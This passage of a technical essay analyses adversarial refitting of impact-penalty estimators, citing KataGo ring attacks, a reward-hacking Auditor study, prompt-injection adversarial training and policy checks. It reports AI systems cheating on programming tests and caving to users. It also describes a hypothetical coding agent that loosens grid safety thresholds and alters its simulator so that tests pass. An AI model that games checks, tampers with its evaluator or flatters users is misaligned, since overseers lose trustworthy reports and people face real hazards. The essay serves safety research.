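where L(E, π) is the average error of E on the pairs that policy π visits. A designer can approximate this by alternating between the two players, which gives the structure of the refitting loop. The difference is in what the policy maximizes. Let P be the true penalty and P̂ the estimated one, both including λ. A penalized policy maximizes R − P̂, so it finds an error only if the error raises its score. An adversary that receives |P̂ − P| as its reward looks for any error, including those that would pay only on another task.

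In the four-route example, the initial estimates were wrong by 7 on route A, 6 on B, 4 on C and 0 on D. The adversary would visit A, B and C in the first three rounds. Once all three were corrected, the penalized policy would choose C, which has a true score of 7, whereas the ordinary loop stopped at D with 6. An adversary rewarded only for finding understated penalties would correct A and B but leave C uncorrected.

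The adversary is hard to train because its reward requires the true penalty at every training step. In the earlier example, labeling one pair for one auxiliary reward took 4,000 simulator steps. At that rate, an adversary that trains for 4 million steps would need 16 billion simulator steps for labeling, about 3,200 times as many as a whole SafeLife run. An untested alternative that would take fewer simulator steps is to train several penalized policies on randomly drawn task rewards. Each policy would find estimator errors that raise its reward on its own task, and the designer would relabel only a sample of the pairs the policies visit.

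An estimator that withstands a few untuned adversaries may have faced only weak ones. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compares learned attackers on reinforcement-learning agents and finds that the settings that work best against one defense often fail against another. Earlier studies had tried as few as 30 attackers per agent, while this one used 2,328 across three attack methods.

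### Nine rounds of attack and defense in Go

The most thorough test of such a loop comes from the board game Go. KataGo was the strongest open-source Go program when the experiments began, and it plays far better than any human. Yet researchers had already trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against a 2022 version. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by leading it to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the ring, which works because KataGo misjudges how safe the ring is.

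KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the resulting programs defended well against the original adversary but not against new ones. A retrained ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. An unrelated attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, won 91% of games against it at a lower search setting. The developer added positions from both attacks to the training. Another ring attack then won 75% of games against the May 2024 version.

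Tseng and colleagues also ran their own nine-round loop. In each round, the defender trained until its win rate against the latest attacker stopped improving, playing 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained further against the improved defender to produce the next attacker. The defender's training data kept games from all earlier rounds, much like a refitting loop that keeps every label.

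The final defender beat all eight earlier attackers but often lost to the ninth and to new attackers from outside the loop. The new attackers did not have access to the defenders from earlier rounds. The table shows the results at different amounts of search, measured in visits (the number of positions the program examines before each move).

| Attacker | Training compute, as a share of the defender's | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
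|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth attacker in the loop | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| Ninth attacker in the loop | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| First new attacker | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| First new attacker | 5% | 4,096 | 4% |
| Second new attacker | 9% | 512 | 91% |

All nine attackers used rings that varied in size, position and the stones inside them. Human players found the variations easy to handle, but the defender had to learn each one separately. This is a practical example of a large eluder dimension, since correcting the program on one ring did little to correct it on the next. A program built on a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, had the same weakness and lost 78% of its games to a retrained ring attack, even at 65,536 visits.

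The result is a serious warning for refitting because Go is an easier case in one respect. The rules give the exact winner of every game, so bad labels cannot explain the failure, while an impact estimator would have to learn from rollouts that only bound the true values. However, a Go attacker trains only to defeat its opponent, while a penalized policy also has a task to do and will not benefit from many of the estimator's errors.

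Finding the attacks in the loop took 18 times as much compute as training against them. The defender also got weaker at ordinary play, losing 66% of games to the original 2022 network at equal search. Tseng and colleagues note that defending against any fixed attack took little compute. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program fully, if researchers can find attacks with less compute.

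### Auditing a reward model

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward model frozen and trains a separate detector against an adversary. The adversary, called the Hacker, is a language model that learns to get high scores from the reward model. The detector, called the Auditor, is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker receives the reward model's score plus a bonus for evading the Auditor. The Auditor trains on the Hacker's newest responses and on a stored set of 1,000 older ones that it had missed.

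The finished Auditor then guides the training of an ordinary policy, whose reward is

reward model's score × (Auditor's probability)^γ

where γ, which is not the discount factor here, is 2 or 3. A response that the Auditor rates as 20% likely to be genuine keeps only 4% of its score when γ is 2. In a test with 500 good responses and 500 exploits, all with high scores, the reward model gave the two groups averages of 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21.

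The researchers also retrained a reward model on the Hacker's responses and trained a policy against it. This is close to one refitting round with data from a dedicated adversary. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, were:

| Measure | Before training | Original reward model | Retrained reward model | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a user who disputes a correct answer | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
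| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Length of summaries, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheats on programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Solves the programming task | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Retraining on adversarial data removed much of the exploitation, and the Auditor removed more. The same was true for the two other language models tested. Beigi and colleagues conclude that a retrained reward model is "a one-time fix" that a policy can eventually evade, while the Auditor acts throughout training. But the Auditor is also frozen while the policy trains. The more relevant difference may be that the Auditor had already faced many versions of a Hacker that was trying to evade it, whereas the reward model had been retrained only once. The comparison therefore doesn't show that auditing works better than repeated refitting.

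The final policy was also not trying to evade the Auditor, so its results don't show how the Auditor would fare against a new Hacker. A Hacker trained only to cheat on programming tests also gave in to users more often, 58.7% of the time compared with 36.2% before training. But an Auditor trained on another kind of exploit did only slightly better than chance at telling programming exploits from genuine answers. The whole procedure took about 72 hours on eight GPUs.

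A designer could build an auditor for an impact estimator in the same way, since the designer can read the estimator's activations. Multiplying the task reward by the auditor's probability would discourage the policy from relying on a suspicious penalty estimate. Training the auditor would still require examples of estimates the designer knows are too low, which again means computing trustworthy labels.

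### Costlier exploits or relocated ones

The strongest evidence that repeated rounds make exploits harder to find comes from language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes large-scale training in which an attacker writes prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that another model reads) and the defending models learn to resist them. The defenders' robustness on held-out tests rose almost steadily, and the attacker had to find stronger and more varied attacks. Training the attacker against many defenders at once kept it from settling on a single attack. Similarly, training policies against estimators from several refitting rounds might expose a wider range of errors.

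*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a similar benefit for reward models. Policies trained against adversarially hardened reward models tended to drift less from their starting point, and a language model judge preferred their responses. Stronger hardening reduced the drift further but did not significantly improve the judge's ratings.

In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of neural networks that correct errors in quantum computers, adversarial training shifted exploits from one weak spot to another. The original attacker's success rate fell from 91.2% to 16.2%, and successful attacks on the main weak spot fell by 96%. A new attacker trained from scratch then found a different weak spot, which accounted for most of its successes. The drop in the original attacker's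 success rate therefore greatly overstated the improvement, although a new weak spot could still be harder to exploit than the old one.

The Go results support both interpretations, depending on how much the defender searches. At 4,096 visits, exploiting the defended program took much more training. The original adversary needed 2,223 GPU-days to win 97% of games against the undefended program, while the ninth attacker won 59% against the final defender after 7,337 GPU-days, counting the earlier attackers it was built from. The first new attacker reached only 4% before its progress stopped. But with 256 visits, the same new attacker won more than 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days, less training than the original adversary had needed to learn to exploit the undefended program.

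An impact estimator that predicts a penalty without search is closer to the low-visit case, where nine rounds brought little protection. A designer with a simulator could move it toward the higher-visit case by checking the estimate with a few rollouts before the agent takes an unfamiliar action. As with labeling, the check would be only as good as the auxiliary policy that runs the rollouts.

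## When could one stop refitting, and what can go wrong before then?

A designer can stop refitting when the latest policy passes a check on the states it reaches. A check of practical size can bound how often the penalty is badly wrong, but it can't rule out rare errors. Each earlier round is also risky, because the policy acts on a faulty penalty before anyone relabels the result.

### Checking the last policy

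Every refitting round ends with a new policy trained against the retrained estimator, and no label yet covers the states that this policy reaches. If the designer runs a fixed number of rounds and deploys the result, the deployed policy is always one that nobody has checked. Running more rounds doesn't change that. The loop should therefore end with a check, based on the earlier stopping test, and no further training:

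1. Freeze the policy and the estimator it trained against.
2. Run the policy for n new episodes and pick one random step from each.
3. Relabel each of these steps and compute its fresh penalty.
4. Accept the policy if no estimated penalty is below the fresh one by more than a tolerance chosen beforehand. Otherwise, add the labels to the data and begin another round.

If the check finds one large error in 1,000 samples, correcting it and retraining produces a new policy, which needs its own check on new episodes before deployment. A passed check also applies only to this policy with this estimator. A new policy trained against the same estimator may reach different states, as some of McKinney and colleagues' relearners did.

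The tolerance has to allow for noise in the labels. In the earlier example with ten rollouts per branch, the difference between the two averages had a standard deviation of about 0.9, so a tolerance of 1 would flag about a quarter of the harmless actions whose estimated penalty is correctly zero. The designer can rerun the flagged pairs with many more rollouts before rejecting the policy. More rollouts don't correct the bias of a weak labeler, so the check can still miss errors that don't show up in its labels.

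### What a clean sample proves

Let p be the share of the policy's visits where the penalty has a large error. The chance that n independent samples contain no such visit is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If none of the n samples has a large error, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n. With 1,000 such samples, large errors could still affect about 0.3% of visits.

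That is a weak guarantee for long episodes. In a 1,000-step episode, 0.3% of visits is three visits, so the check can't rule out a policy that breaks three vases every time it runs. Limiting large errors to one per 100 episodes takes 300,000 clean samples. Using the earlier figure of 4,000 simulator steps to label one pair for one auxiliary reward, this would need 1.2 billion steps, 240 times as many as a whole SafeLife run.

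The size of the errors matters as much as their frequency. If δ is the tolerance and M is the largest possible penalty, the average understatement per visit is at most about

δ + (3/n) · M

With γ = 0.97 and auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, M is about 33 before multiplication by λ. With a tolerance of 0.02 and 1,000 clean samples, the bound is 0.02 + 0.1, so rare errors could contribute five times as much as the small errors allowed on every visit. Reducing the rare errors' contribution to 0.02 takes 5,000 clean samples, or 37,500 if γ is 0.996 and M is 250.

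Repeating the check weakens it further. Suppose each round produces a policy with large errors on 0.3% of its visits. Each policy has a 5% chance of passing a check with 1,000 samples, so the chance that at least one passes within ten rounds is about 40%. To keep the total risk near 5%, the designer can limit the chance of passing to 0.5% per round. The bound then becomes 5.3/n, and each check needs about 1,770 samples instead of 1,000.

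Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) describe the same problem for whole agents in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. In their example, a self-driving car company considers one accident to outweigh the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. To show that the car is worth deploying, the company would have to test-drive it for at least 100 million miles. By the 3/n bound, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million miles without an accident. In one of their simulations, a humanoid robot learned to stand over 300,000 training episodes and then fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more episodes than training did to have a 95% chance of seeing one fall.

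### Searching where errors are likely

The designer can find errors with fewer labels by sampling some pairs more often, such as those where several estimators disagree or where the action earns a high task reward. High-reward actions matter because a policy will take an action with an understated penalty only if the reward outweighs that penalty.

Suppose large errors affect 0.1% of visits, and all of them lie in the 1% of visits that such a rule flags. A uniform sample of 1,000 visits has a 37% chance of missing them all. One in ten flagged visits has a large error, so a sample of 50 flagged visits has a 0.5% chance of missing them all.

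Targeted sampling improves the chance of finding an error only if the errors are concentrated among the visits the rule flags. The estimators can share an error, and task reward can also be a poor guide, because the robot is rewarded for delivering the laundry, many steps after it hits the vase. If the designer samples 500 flagged visits and 500 unflagged ones and finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate among unflagged visits is 0.6%, twice the overall bound that 1,000 uniform samples would give. Finding no errors therefore gives a stronger guarantee than uniform sampling only if the designer assumes that the unflagged visits are safe.

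Uesato and colleagues trained a network on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which failed more often, to predict how likely the agent was to fail from a given starting situation. They then tested the final agent from the situations with the highest predicted risk. In the median case, this found a fall after 33 episodes instead of 110,000, and a crash in a driving simulator after 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

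They could also estimate the overall failure rate by giving less weight to the situations they had oversampled. For the humanoid, getting within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence took 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing. The estimate is unbiased as long as every situation that can lead to failure has some chance of being selected. But if the predictor underestimates the risk of a dangerous situation, a limited sample will often give a failure rate that is too low.

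In a refitting loop, the labels from earlier rounds could train a similar predictor of estimator errors. The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to the earlier ones. Refitting makes that assumption somewhat less safe, because each round corrects the errors that the predictor would learn from. Uesato and colleagues also replayed all the situations in which the agent had failed during training. One humanoid agent fell in none of these situations but still fell in others. A designer who tests a refitted estimator only on old errors could be falsely reassured in the same way.

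#### Forecasting errors that the sample lacks

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the worst case by extrapolation. Applied to a refitting check, the method would use the size of the error at each sampled pair as a risk score. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of pairs above a given score often falls nearly linearly as the score rises. If one pair in 100 has an error above 0.5 and one in 1,000 has an error above 1, each tenfold drop in the share raises the error threshold by 0.5, so the method would forecast that one pair in a million has an error above 2.5.

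The forecast fails if the sample lacks the kind of state that causes the worst errors. A sample without vases would not reveal the laundry robot's error, an understatement of 4. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if scores on common inputs carry little information about rare ones, no forecaster that sees only common inputs can do better.

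They therefore changed the model instead of the forecaster. During training, they repeatedly used a small set of inputs to forecast the highest scores in a large set, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a gridworld with rare traps, this reduced the squared error on new levels by a factor of 14 and improved the agent's return. A designer could try the same with a penalized policy, training it so that its worst penalty errors can be forecast from its ordinary ones, but this is untested.

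### The harm comes before the label

In the four-route example, the agent took each harmful route once before the designer corrected its penalty. In real training, a policy usually exploits an error many times before the designer corrects it, because training rewards it for doing so. If a policy trains for 3.9 million steps in episodes of 1,000 steps and discovers the route through the vase at the halfway point, it will break about 1,950 vases before the designer relabels the first one.

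Turner and colleagues, who introduced the penalty, note in their 2020 paper that their method constrains only the learned policy, so the agent "can still make expensive mistakes during training". In their 2019 paper, they leave such mistakes to safe reinforcement learning, a separate field that tries to avoid irrecoverable errors while an agent learns.

In the 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues describe reward design as a repeated game in which the designer provides a reward function, the agent optimizes it, and the designer corrects it. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment in one round, correcting the reward in the next doesn't bring the equipment back. The penalty is meant to keep the agent from doing irreversible damage while the designer is still correcting the reward. In a refitting loop, however, the designer is correcting the penalty itself, so the penalty is least reliable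 in the early rounds, when it should be guarding against other mistakes.

Running the rounds in a simulator avoids this damage, but the 3/n bound then applies only to simulated visits. If the simulator has no glass tables, clean samples from it don't limit the errors around glass tables, however many samples there are. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) argues that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet new situations in the real world, however carefully they train in a laboratory. Turner and colleagues warn developers not to "blindly rely on even a well-tested side effect penalty".

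A designer could reasonably refit in simulation until a policy passes the check, then run it in the real environment under supervision and check it again on real states. The second check is harder because, without a reset, the designer observes at most one of the two values in the penalty. The designer has to estimate the other from a simulated copy of the state or from similar situations where the robot chose differently.

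### States with no way back

Some mistakes can't be corrected afterward. Plaut and colleagues give an example called Heaven or Hell, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no other information can't tell which is which. It can't try both without a reset, and if it tries neither, it may miss the high reward.

A refitting loop without resets has the same problem. If the estimator understates the penalty for the harmful action, the policy takes it, and the new label comes too late for the agent to choose differently. The label can still help robots in other houses avoid the action, but only if the harm is small enough to tolerate from one robot.

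Plaut and colleagues' solution is to let the agent ask a human mentor to show it what to do. The agent acts alone in familiar states and asks for help in states far from those it has already seen. They define regret as how much less total reward the agent earns than the mentor would from the same starting state. They prove that both the average regret per step and the rate at which the agent asks for help approach zero over time, even in an environment with infinitely many states and no resets.

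The mentor only has to choose a good action, not estimate attainable utility, which avoids much of the labeling problem. In a refitting loop, the robot could ask the mentor before acting in a state far from any labeled one, and the designer could label that state later in a simulator.

The guarantee requires a distance measure under which knowledge transfers between nearby states, but a room with a vase may look very similar to a room without one. The guarantee can also take a very long time to become useful. In an n-dimensional state space, the regret bound grows with time T as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so halving the bound on average regret per step takes 16 times as many steps in one dimension and about 4 million times as many in ten.

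Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The designer of a refitting loop would need to know that the mentor's policy belongs to such a class before letting the loop stop asking questions.

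### When old labels expire

Labels of attainable utility stay valid in a fixed environment, but they expire when the policy changes something that the state description leaves out. Suppose the laundry robot jams the cupboard door, and the description records only whether the door is open or closed. The same description now covers a situation with fewer options, so its old labels are wrong. If the description recorded the jam, the robot would have reached a new state and the old labels would still hold. The policy can also change how people behave. For example, a family that gets used to the robot might start leaving vases on the floor.

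This removes the limit on the number of rounds. The earlier counting argument relied on each pair needing only one label, but if the environment keeps changing, the same pair can need a new label in every round. The designer can test for expired labels by relabeling a random sample of old pairs. If none of 300 has changed, the 3/n bound limits the share of expired labels to about 1%. If some have changed, the designer should discard the old data or add the missing feature to the state.

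A policy might also change the process that produces the labels. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages, and modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. If that simulator also produced the labels for an impact penalty, the fresh labels would agree with the faulty estimates, and the policy would pass the check.

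Ordinary refitting creates little incentive for a policy to tamper with its own future labels, because training does not credit an action for what happens in later rounds. In the grid example, the incentive to tamper comes from the task itself. The designer should still run the labeler on a separate copy of the simulator that the policy can't write to. Relabeling a few states with exactly known values in every round would reveal some kinds of damage.

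### Penalties that stay too high

Like the loop, the check misses overstated penalties on actions that the policy avoids. These errors usually make the agent less useful rather than less safe, except in the case described earlier, where the estimator overstates the penalty on every harmless option.

The designer can estimate the loss by training a second policy in the simulator without the penalty and comparing task rewards. The gap is roughly the most reward that overstated penalties could be taking away. In one set of SafeLife tests, Turner and colleagues' agent earned 98% of the reward of the agent without a penalty, so correcting overstated penalties could have added little. Where the gap is large, they warn that developers may be tempted to "cut corners" on safety to keep up with competitors. One way to do that is to reduce λ, which weakens the correct penalties along with the overstated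 ones.

The earlier limit on penalties for reversible actions can correct some of these errors without any visits. If γ is 0.97 and the agent can move with certainty between the outcome of an action and the outcome of waiting in five steps each way, the true penalty before multiplying by λ is at most about 4.7. The designer can lower any higher estimate for such an action to that limit.

Other cases need data from outside the loop. Deliberate exploration, such as the reduction for untried routes described earlier, is safe in a simulator but can cause harm elsewhere. A safer source is a reference policy, such as a person or a simple program that does the task acceptably. The designer relabels the states it visits along with those the penalized policy visits. In the four-route example, a reference that took route C would reveal C's true penalty, and the loop would settle on C instead of D.

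The reference doesn't have to be the best possible policy. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kosoy, in which an agent can eventually earn the best possible reward with help from a mentor who takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The proof assumes finitely many states and hypotheses about the environment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a reference for the opposite purpose, mainly to find rewards that are too high. The same runs could serve both purposes in a refitting loop.

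### Objectives fixed in advance

Marklund and colleagues give a theoretical reason not to stop updating an objective. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes rather than actions, as imitating a person would. They worry about a very capable agent that pursues such an objective after the designer has stopped updating it. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set no higher than what the designer could get from an agent that knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world and do far more harm than an untrained one that falls over and lies still.

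They prove a lower bound on how much information the designer has to provide about the true objective to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ (1/p) · D

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips. The first succeeds with probability equal to the safety threshold, and the second succeeds about as often as optimizing an unrelated objective gives good results. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also at most one in a billion, the designer has to provide at least 2.3 billion bits. For real agents, Marklund and colleagues expect D to be much larger, since describing even one safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes.

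The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. A second version lets the designer's information generalize within groups of similar outcomes, but the paper argues that the requirement would remain prohibitive. The theorem also assumes that, given the true objective, the agent's objective doesn't depend on the environment. This seems to exclude impact penalties, because attainable utilities depend on what the environment allows, including what would happen if the agent did nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a frozen impact penalty leads to catastrophe. The concern still applies, because a designer can correct known failures but can't list every failure in advance.

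The first of two remedies that Marklund and colleagues propose is to keep learning what people want while the agent acts. The designer can respond to the agent's behavior, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it may learn about the designer's wishes from the environment. Refitting is a limited form of this. It updates the objective with evidence from the agent's own behavior, but that evidence is about attainable utility, not people's preferences. Marklund and colleagues call continued learning a candidate and leave the question of when it can prevent catastrophe to future work. An agent that learns during deployment can also cause harm before it is corrected.

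Their second remedy is to limit the agent's capabilities, for example by stopping training early or keeping the policy close to a trusted one. They prove that even a little information about the true objective can improve on the uninformed baseline if the constraint is tight enough. This suggests a way to continue training after a policy passes the check. If the estimator stays the same and the new policy's visits differ from the old policy's by at most a share d, large errors can affect at most 3/n + d of its visits. With 1,000 clean samples and a change of 1%, the limit is 1.3%. The constraint has to apply to visits, not just to individual actions, because one different action can lead to entirely different states. A policy that acts differently on 0.1% of steps will do so at least once in about 63% of 1,000-step episodes.
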